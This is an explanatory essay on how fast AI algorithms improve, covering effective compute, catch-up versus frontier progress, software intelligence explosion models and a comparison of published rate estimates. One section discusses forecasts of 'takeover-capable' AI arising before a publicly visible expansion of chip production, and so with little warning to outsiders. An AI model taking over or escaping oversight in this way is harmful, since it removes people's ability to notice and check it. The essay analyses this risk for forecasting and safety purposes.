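# Very fast algorithmic progress by the time AGI arrives, without a software-only singularity

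## The claim and the terms it needs

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, training data and training procedures. Companies also buy more and better chips every year and use them for larger training runs. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, usually rest on assumptions about both trends.

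Some forecasters expect algorithms to be improving extremely fast by the time AGI arrives, even if AI never enters a loop in which each generation of systems builds the next one faster than the last.

This claim separates two questions that discussions of AI often merge. The first is how much the computation needed for a given ability falls in the year AGI arrives. The second is whether progress would then run away, meaning that it would keep speeding up by itself, with no new chips, because AI systems were doing the research. The answers can differ. Algorithms might become a hundred times more efficient every year for three years and then stall, which would be very fast progress without a runaway. A runaway could also begin so slowly that for years nobody would call it fast. The runaway loop is the best-known argument for very fast progress, but doubting it is not enough to conclude that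 progress will be moderate.

### A curve that shifts left

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and a large training run might take 10²⁵ of them.

An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains algorithmic progress with a graph. The horizontal axis is training compute and the vertical axis is capability. If a developer trains models of different sizes with one fixed set of methods, the results form a rising line, because more compute gives a more capable model. A better method, such as a better way to filter the training data, moves the whole line to the left, so reaching a given capability takes less compute.

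Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of five, from 10²⁵ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁴. A developer who still uses 10²⁵ FLOP gets a better model, one that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods. The developer's effective compute is then 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the training compute actually used multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If a company quadruples its training compute in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold.

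The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading here, because better data shifts the line just as a better architecture does. The Epoch AI essay uses "software progress" instead because data may account for most of the gain. More efficient ways of running a finished model are separate, and the graph doesn't include them.

The graph also relies on the assumption that the old and new lines are parallel, which may be false. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, the line gets steeper as it moves, and the gain might be fivefold at one scale and fiftyfold at another. The efficiency gain then has to be stated for a particular scale. It also becomes hard to separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of scale, since an old idea can deliver growing gains merely because companies keep training larger models.

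### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. To estimate it, an analyst needs each model's release date, capability score and estimated training compute. The analyst then picks a capability level, finds the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and calculates how fast that minimum falls.

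Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the best available capability, for a given growth of compute. People who ask how quickly AI will be moving at the time of AGI mostly want to know this, since they have the leading systems in mind. But nobody can observe it. To measure how much more efficient the methods of 2025 are at the frontier than those of 2020, we would need to know how much compute the 2020 methods would have needed to reach the best capability of 2025, and nobody in 2020 trained a model that large. If somebody had, the capability would have existed since 2020, and later models that matched it with less compute would have been catching up.

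Researchers get around this by training a series of smaller models with the old methods, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. How far to trust the extension is always open to dispute. Records of released models cannot settle that dispute because, as the Epoch AI essay points out, they do not show what a GPT-4 ten times larger, built with the techniques of its day, could have done.

Catch-up progress can easily be faster than progress at the frontier. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting treats this as an efficiency gain of more than thirty times because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. But if the largest model anyone has trained took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling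 it doesn't give anyone a better model for 10²⁵ FLOP. Catch-up can also be faster because followers know from the start that the capability is reachable, and sometimes know how the leader reached it.

Frontier progress could also be faster than catch-up progress. If extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, old methods might need an enormous amount of it to match a new system, and a modest-looking improvement in algorithms would be equivalent to a huge increase in compute. So a measured catch-up rate of, say, 20× a year is neither an upper nor a lower bound on frontier progress.

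### How fast is "extremely fast"?

Forecasters express the rate of algorithmic progress in three interchangeable ways. A rate of 10× a year means that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a tenth in twelve months. Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so 10× a year is one OOM a year. Others give how long the required compute takes to halve.

| Rate per year | OOMs per year | Required compute halves every | A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes, in two years |
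|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | about 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10× | 1 | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100× | 2 | 1.8 months | 10²² FLOP |

The differences compound quickly. After two years at 3× a year, reaching the capability in the last column still takes a very large training run. At 100× a year, it takes a ten-thousandth of the original compute, so many more organisations could develop it.

No agreed threshold separates "fast" from "extremely fast". The Epoch AI essay's best guess for the current rate of software progress is already around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The essay expects AI progress to speed up if AI automates AI research, but gives only about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. Someone who thinks 3× a year is normal would call 10× a dramatic acceleration, while 10× is the essay's estimate of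 the current rate. Two people can agree that progress will be "extremely fast" and mean rates that differ by a factor of a thousand, so the term is of little use without a number.

### Speed without a self-sustaining loop

A software-only singularity is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI software progress, driven by AI labor, while computing power stays fixed. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further one takes more work.

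Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the contest with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The growing staff then needs three months for the second doubling and four and a half for the third, so progress continues but slows down. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers finish the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, each later doubling comes sooner still, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating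 progress is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Economists' models of this process express the same contest as a single number, r, the returns to software research and development. Tom Davidson describes r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. On fixed hardware, progress speeds up if r is above one, continues at a steady exponential pace if r is exactly one, and slows if r is below one.

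The parameter r does not measure the starting speed. Automation could multiply the amount of research many times over, whether r was high or low. If this jump does not lead to further acceleration, it is a one-time speed-up. Forethought works through a case in which software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research, and r is 0.7, well short of a singularity. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with how much the best AI systems now improve in a year with the help of new hardware and higher spending.

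The whole result depends on the assumed monthly doubling at the start. The thirtyfold figure also measures something different from the rates in the table. "Software" doubles here when the same chips do twice as much useful cognitive work, whereas algorithmic progress concerns the compute needed for training. Davidson says that converting capability gains into equivalent gains in running efficiency requires speculative assumptions.

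In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related argument about technology as a whole. They expect something like a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, even if there is no software feedback loop, compute stops growing and gains in algorithmic efficiency slow.

### Where the claim was set out

Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguished fast progress from the software-only singularity in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. The comment dates from the very end of 2024 or early 2025, since it describes the reasoning models o1 and o3 as developments of 2024 and a reply to it mentions DeepSeek-V3, released in the last week of December 2024.

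They asked whether leading developers could build AI capable of taking over the world before using AI to expand the production of computing power more than tenfold. This expansion must come on top of the existing trend, and AI labor must cause it, either by working on chips directly or by earning the money to pay for them. Switching factories from phone chips to AI chips does not count. AI took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at the chipmaker TSMC when they wrote, so switching could have doubled AI chip production a few times.

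Chip production matters to them because expanding it is publicly visible and slow, since new factories take time to build. If OpenAI were selling AI labor to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chip factories depend on, the world would know that AI had become transformative, and ASML and the Dutch government would have some say in what happened next. A developer who could skip this expansion might reach dangerous capabilities with far less warning to outsiders.

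Greenblatt and Mallen put the chance that skipping the expansion of chip production is feasible at about 75%, if AI systems that dominate top human experts arrive before 2040. They put the chance that it will be skipped in practice at about 60%. The two figures are close because expanding chip production is hard, and a developer who can do without it probably will. They thought it reasonably likely that they would revise both numbers. They were unsure what level of capability a takeover would require, how much revenue a tenfold expansion would need, and whether a threefold expansion might already alert the world.

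The meaning of "takeover-capable" was also disputed. The comment defines it as having a better than 25% chance of taking over successfully, alone or with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. Someone replied that a leading AI company might already pass this test, because being the only holder of powerful AI is such an advantage in itself. The commenter agreed that the notion was problematic but thought the alternatives in that reply were worse.

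They listed several routes to this outcome, including a software-only singularity, a high default rate of progress, and a one-time speed-up from automation. In the discussion below the comment, Greenblatt gave roughly 50% to a software-only singularity being feasible, by which he meant gains of more than 500× above trend, or over five years of ordinary algorithmic progress. If that 50% holds under the same 2040 condition, at least 25 of the 75 percentage points must come from worlds where no such singularity is possible, so the outcome is at least 50% likely in those worlds. That figure is not the probability of very fast algorithmic progress, because some of the other routes depend on buying more chips or on rivals being too weak to force faster progress.

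One sceptic in the thread thought the estimates too high. They argued that AI has advanced because hardware, algorithms and spending all grew together. In their view, algorithms have always scaled up faster than chip production and the historical trend already includes that advantage, so they saw no reason for algorithmic progress to accelerate sharply at the takeover-capable level in particular. This is a strong objection to any account in which algorithms suddenly begin to matter much more than before, but a weaker one to the simplest version of the claim, which requires only that algorithmic progress is already fast and continues at its present rate until AGI.

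## Routes to fast progress that need no self-sustaining loop

Greenblatt and Mallen list four routes to fast progress. The simplest is that algorithmic progress is already fast and will continue at its present rate. The others are that investment keeps supplying researchers with chips and colleagues, that one discovery opens up a series of easy improvements, and that AI gives research a single large boost when it takes over the work.

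### The ordinary pace is already high

In the thread under the LessWrong comment, Greenblatt put algorithmic progress in language models at a factor of three to four a year. He gave an example in an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Greenblatt thinks a developer with that much compute and 2026 methods could train a model moderately better than GPT-4, which was the leading system about three years before the interview.

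That is a hypothetical case of catch-up progress, so help from larger models may flatter the rate.

How much a given rate of progress matters depends on how much AI improves with more effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts ordinary growth in effective compute at about 15× a year, or 1.2 OOMs, counting both training compute and algorithmic progress. Its rule of thumb is that each further OOM lets a developer run three times as many copies of an AI, each a quarter faster and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. In a profession of two million people, about five standard deviations separate the median member from the best. If the rule held across that whole range, AI would get from the median to the top in about three and a half years without any acceleration. Closing the gap between an AI company's median employee and its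 few best researchers, perhaps three standard deviations, would take around two years.

The evidence for the rule is thin. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT and the GRE, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. The reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation above the previous model in competitive programming. Comparisons of human brain size with IQ suggest a higher figure, from two to six. But exams and programming contests are very different from running a research project, and the post's author calls the exercise speculative. The author also suspects that the rule overstates progress near the top of the human range, because AI has taken a long time to cross that range in the past.

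A post called *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives another rough measure of how steeply capability rises with compute, based on how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can complete. By this measure, an AI that can do tasks that take a person a day could do tasks that take a working week if it were trained with ten times the compute. If the later models also had better algorithms, this overstates the effect of compute.

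If algorithmic progress continues at its present rate, it will be fast by any ordinary standard when AGI arrives. If ability rises steeply with effective compute, a moderate rate is enough to produce startling systems, and someone who watched only the systems would overestimate how fast algorithms were improving. I expect most disagreement to be about whether the present rate will persist, because nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

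### Money and chips keep arriving before AGI

AI companies can buy more computing power without AGI if they have customers and investors. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Todd warns that Anthropic's growth may slow towards the industry's rate, now that it has caught up with OpenAI and has less market share left to win.

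Money helps only if there are chips to buy. When AI used about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, Greenblatt and Mallen saw plenty of room for that share to grow. TSMC's total revenue was about $100 billion a year, so AI companies could outbid phone makers for capacity at existing factories with far less income than building many new factories would require.

They have since used up much of that room. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of the 2026 output of N3, the family of TSMC processes to which the main AI chips are moving, and they model 86% for 2027. TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, found that smartphones' share fell from 46% to 29% while high-performance computing's share rose from 36% to 58%. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports shares of 21% and 68% for the third quarter of 2026. The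 output and revenue figures aren't directly comparable, because N3 is only one family of processes and high-performance computing includes processors that have little to do with AI. Even so, there is clearly much less capacity left to convert than at the start of 2025.

Converting production from phone chips to AI chips also requires stacks of high-bandwidth memory and special packaging to join the parts. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic. A factory that switched from phone chips to AI chips would therefore have had trouble finishing them. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought that the packaging shortage had eased, but that memory and N3 capacity were short. They calculated that using a quarter of the year's smartphone N3 wafers for AI would yield about 700,000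 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, if there were enough memory and packaging.

New chip factories are slow to build. TSMC has run out of clean-room space, so it must construct buildings before it can install more machines. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports nearly 25 construction projects and planned capital spending of $60–64 billion for 2026, but an N3 factory announced in October will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026. Total computing capacity is growing faster than that, presumably because newer chips do more work per wafer and AI is still gaining share. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated this growth at 2.6× in a year.

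Whether all this speeds up algorithms depends on what the companies do with the chips. Greenblatt told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI used very roughly half of its compute for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for customers. In the LessWrong thread he guessed, partly from polling, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower. If that holds in the other direction, ten times the compute would make them about 2.5 times faster.

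One difficulty, raised by Tom Davidson, is that the most informative experiments may be those close in size to the best current models. These models have grown about as fast as the compute available for experiments, so researchers can run no more experiments near that size than before. Developers can partly avoid this by keeping their models small. Greenblatt thinks they have done so, and gives this as one reason why a million tokens (word fragments) of output from Anthropic's Mythos cost only about $50, compared with roughly $30 from GPT-4 three years earlier.

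By Greenblatt's early-2025 figures, each year's three- to fourfold algorithmic progress took about four times as much hardware and twice as much quality-adjusted staff as the year before. On those numbers, continued investment is mainly a reason to expect the current rate of progress to last. Much faster progress would require inputs to grow faster than they have been, which the chip supply makes hard before 2028.

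### A discovery that opens up easy gains

Sometimes researchers find a new method and make rapid progress until they run out of obvious improvements to it. Greenblatt and Mallen cite the reasoning models of 2024. OpenAI trained these models to work through problems step by step, using reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that during 2024, AI went from around the bottom fifth of competitors on the competitive programming site Codeforces to the top 50 people, going by a statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

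The precedent is only partial. The gains were largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Greenblatt noted that the models remained considerably weaker at writing. Some of the burst also came from higher spending. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and Redwood Research attributes part of the gain between them to that increase. A developer can multiply spending on a new kind of training very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but can't keep doing so for long once it is a large part.

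On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said that the same kind of training could probably have produced interesting results in mathematics with GPT-3, years earlier, if someone had done it well. He blames the delay on bugs, badly chosen settings and a lack of practical intuition. If he is right, other methods of similar value may already be within reach of existing chips. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pointed out that many people were trying to crack reasoning in 2022, and that success came only after companies had vastly more compute. Greenblatt partly agreed, since plentiful compute lets researchers get results from a flawed implementation. To the extent that Patel is right, such discoveries come with growth in compute, so the historical trend already includes them and a chip shortage would make them rarer.

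The discovery also has to come shortly before AGI, because the easy gains from one made five years earlier may be gone by the time AGI arrives. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, AGI will probably come soon after that idea, while improvements are still easy, which makes good timing more likely than chance alone would. This doesn't apply if present methods are enough. Even a necessary idea may first appear in a weak form that developers mix into existing systems, in which case progress would speed up gradually.

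### One large push from automation

AI companies are likely to automate their own research before most other work. They understand it better than other people's work, they pay their researchers extremely well, and they can check many of the results automatically. Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research first and then outdo people at every job, probably within a year. If that order is right, automation will already have sped up AI research by the time AGI arrives.

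Redwood Research guesses that a company at that point could run the equivalent of 20,000 AI researchers, each working fifty times faster than a person and about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. A one-time speed-up is enough only if this workforce greatly raises the pace of discovery as soon as it starts.

A company that automated its AI research would gain researchers without a matching increase in computing power. In Greenblatt's very speculative picture of such a company, a fifth of its compute runs the AI researchers, three-fifths goes to experiments and a fifth to training, leaving almost none for customers. The share for experiments is only slightly higher than the half he estimates for OpenAI. The new researchers would therefore have to learn far more from each experiment than people do now.

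Some of that looks achievable. Greenblatt expects AI to become very good at finding bugs, which have spoiled expensive training runs, because developers can plant bugs in training code and reward a model for spotting them. He is less sure that AI will become good at making decisions about the largest experiments, because a company can run only a few of them, which gives AI little practice. AI's help to researchers in early 2026 is weak evidence either way, though Todd says that even Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold labor uplift implied less than a doubling of overall progress.

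Greenblatt's median forecast is four or five years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. That forecast doesn't apply to a one-time speed-up, because he assumes that better AI systems keep feeding back into the research. His conversion from overall AI progress to algorithmic progress is still useful here. He estimates that five years of overall progress on a fixed stock of chips would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, since better algorithms would have to make up for the missing growth in compute.

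### How the routes combine

Gains from growth in training compute and from algorithmic progress multiply. If automation doubles the pace of research, one year brings two years' worth of algorithmic progress, so a yearly algorithmic gain of 3.5 times becomes 3.5², or about 12 times.

| Training compute per year | Pace of research | Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
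| 4× | as now | 3.5× | 14× |
| 2.6× | as now | 3.5× | 9× |
| 2.6× | doubled | 12× | 32× |
| no growth | doubled | 12× | 12× |

The first row uses Greenblatt's early-2025 figures. The 2.6× is Epoch AI's growth rate for total computing capacity, used here as a stand-in for slower growth in training runs. In the last row, algorithms improve more than three times as much per year as in the first, but effective compute grows slightly more slowly, so very fast algorithmic progress can coincide with quite ordinary gains in capability.

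Only a major discovery or automation would clearly make algorithms improve faster than they do now. Investment mostly sustains the current rate, and when companies spend the new chips on bigger training runs, they get more capable models without better algorithms. If ability rises steeply with effective compute, every row of the table implies a larger gain in ability, but the figures stay the same.

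The four routes also tend to fail together. A chip shortage, for example, would slow ordinary research, leave automated researchers with too few chips for their experiments, and perhaps delay the next discovery. The chance that at least one route works is therefore lower than it would be if the four were independent.

### Has everything simply grown together?

Greenblatt replied to the sceptic in the LessWrong thread that hardware, algorithms and spending have not really grown together. Each AI company's spending on hardware had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while chip production had grown far more slowly. Their purchases could outpace production because AI took a rising share of chip factories' capacity, by then around 20% of TSMC's volume. If the trend continued, AI would need more than all of TSMC's output by 2027. So the slow growth of factories had not yet held AI back, and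 the historical record could not show what would happen when it did.

The figures from 2026 broadly support him. AI chips do not use all of TSMC's capacity, but 86% of N3 output in 2027 would be close to a limit for the process that matters most. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow.

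The sceptic then concluded that if the spare chips are about to run out, AI progress should fall below its historical trend, even if it stays fast in absolute terms. The case for reaching takeover-capable AI without a huge expansion of chip production would then depend on that AI arriving soon.

Greenblatt thought that less depended on an early date. If takeover-capable AI came only around 2040, he expected AI's economic value to grow slowly for a long time, with faster progress near the end. Paying for a tenfold expansion of chip production would take well over $1 trillion of economic value a year, and he doubted that AI would produce that much long before it became takeover-capable. He conceded that steady progress until 2040 would leave enough time to build the factories.

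I think the reply's correction of the history is right. Chip production did not keep pace with the rest, and the past trend is a poor guide to a period when chip production becomes the limit. But the reply gives much less reason to think that algorithmic progress will speed up. Experiments use the same chips as everything else, so a shortage is a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress, even if algorithms account for a larger share of the progress that remains.

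The sceptic's other point, that there is nothing special about the threshold, holds for the ordinary pace and for investment but not for automation, because AI that can do nearly all cognitive work can also do AI research. Automation would have to speed up research a lot, however. In the table, doubling the pace of research does not quite make up for an end to growth in training compute.

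## Estimates from the record of released models

The simplest way for algorithmic progress to be very fast when AGI arrives is for the present rate to be high and to continue. Most estimates of that rate come from records of released models, which analysts use in two main ways. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from about 3× to about 60× a year.

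### Early measurements in image recognition

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, on a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives their result as the required compute halving every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Translation improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites another comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, which works out to nearly 4× a year.

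In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a statistical model to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) gives their 95% interval as four to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× a year. The interval is this wide even though the field had a standard test and about a decade of results.

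### A line through the cheapest models

The more intuitive method measures catch-up progress at one capability level, such as a score of 40 on an index. The analyst takes the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line is the yearly rate of progress. The analyst repeats this at other levels and averages the slopes.

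In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.) Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results on ten standard tests. The slopes varied widely. At an index score of 20, the required compute fell 8.6× a year. At 25 it fell 210×, at 40 it fell 16.5×, and at 45 it fell about 30,000×. The median across all levels was 16×. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

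The weighted average depends heavily on two capability levels. Removing the 45-point level, with Scher's other weights unchanged, lowers it from 57× to 25×. Removing the 25-point level as well lowers it to 17×, almost the same as the median. The median is therefore a better summary of these data. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20× a year for catch-up progress, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

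### An equation for all the models at once

The statistical method uses every model in the record, including those that didn't set a new low for compute. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from the size of a training run, and counts any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. An error in the estimated effect of compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method with how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

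Ho and colleagues fitted such an equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023:

L = E + A / Nₑᵅ + B / Dₑᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as models and datasets grow.

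Nₑ and Dₑ are the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Algorithmic progress enters the equation through them:

Nₑ = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

Dₑ = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

N is the actual number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the actual number of tokens in the training data. Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, and exp is the exponential function. A model from 2020 thus behaves like a model from 2015 with a larger N and D.

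Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so effective compute grows at the combined rate α′ + β′. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years. For example, if the two rates sum to 1.1, the compute needed halves every 7.6 months, or falls by a factor of 3 each year.

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Most versions set E to zero because the data were too poor to estimate it. The preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, or about 4× a year, and the median across versions was 7.5 months, or 3×. Their headline figure is a halving about every eight months, with a 90% interval from two to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year.

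The conference abstract by Ho and colleagues gives a much narrower 95% interval, from five to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives a rate of 2–6× a year, which matches the narrow interval. That range is much more precise than the wide interval would justify.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind later replaced loss with a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale and related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

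C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from twelve of Meta's Llama models, which belong to three families. Models within a family share their methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The researchers then used k to calculate b for each leading model and measured how fast b rose. They got a k of 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

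That result depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also got a median of 10× by drawing lines through the models trained with the least compute, and 20× from an ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date.

The largest dataset so far is in Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. Their equation has a separate term for each major developer, so that differences between companies don't distort the general trend. They found that reaching a given score would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the first part of the period as in the last part. The midpoints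 of the two parts are about 19.5 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the gain was elevenfold, or about 4.4× a year.

### The estimates side by side

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated algorithmic progress in 2025 at about 3× a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5–10× a year. They then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on profit margins, removed the fall in hardware costs, and attributed the remaining 3× or so a year to algorithms. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four earlier estimates and got 2.5× a year.

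| Estimate | Data | Method | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Equation for loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Length of tasks that AI can complete | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Combined benchmark scores | Effect of compute taken from Llama families | 6× | 2× to 50× |
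| | | Lines through cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| | | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| MIRI (2025) | Index scores, 2023–2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 16× median, 57× weighted | 2× to 200×, around a judgement of 20× |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Prices of open models | Price fall after removing hardware | 3× | 1.5× to 7× |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Equation with developer terms | 3.5× | – |
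| Tadepalli (2026) | Four earlier estimates | Weighted average | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Epoch AI essay (2026) | Earlier literature | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The rows are not fully independent. Anson Ho wrote the Epoch AI essay and is the first author of both the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Tadepalli's pool includes the 2024 paper and *The Price of Progress*. It also includes a very low figure from laboratory experiments that covers only gains independent of scale. Without that figure, the pool gives about 3×.

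The rows also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three similar rates together: Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving, the 3× from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho and colleagues' rate is for the compute needed to train a model, while the rate from *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of running one. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which uses more training compute. So the two rates could move in opposite directions, and their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

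### Typical models and the cheapest ones

Much of the gap between 3× and 60× comes from whether one tracks typical models or those that needed the least compute to reach a given score. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the general trend is 3.5× a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or about 6× a year if the fall took the whole 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or around 60× a year on the same assumption.

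The least compute that any released model has needed to reach a given score can keep falling even without algorithmic progress. Models vary widely in estimated efficiency because some suit a particular test, some developers got lucky, and some compute estimates are wrong. As developers release more models, the most efficient one is likely to be further from the average. Among the models of a single major developer, after allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. If that spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of fifty models will typically be about five times as efficient as the best of five. A tenfold increase in releases could therefore be mistaken for progress that made models five times as efficient.

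The models that take the least compute to train are relevant to how soon a small organisation could train a dangerous system, but much less relevant to how fast the leading systems are improving. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the leading systems' performance to compute, since the training compute of the top-scoring model in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold. That figure overstates compute growth at the real frontier, because their comparison starts with Llama 2 70B rather than GPT-4, a stronger model from the same period. Their result is still a good reason not to treat a catch-up rate of 60× as the rate of progress at the frontier.

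### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. In MIRI's analysis, Scher predicted that within a year somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much.

A commenter who had criticised the method replied with a forecast of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 12.7-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The two central forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. At the older rate of 3× a year, the requirement would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just outside the critic's interval. So even the critic thought that rate unlikely here, though partly because they expected this kind of measurement to exaggerate catch-up progress.

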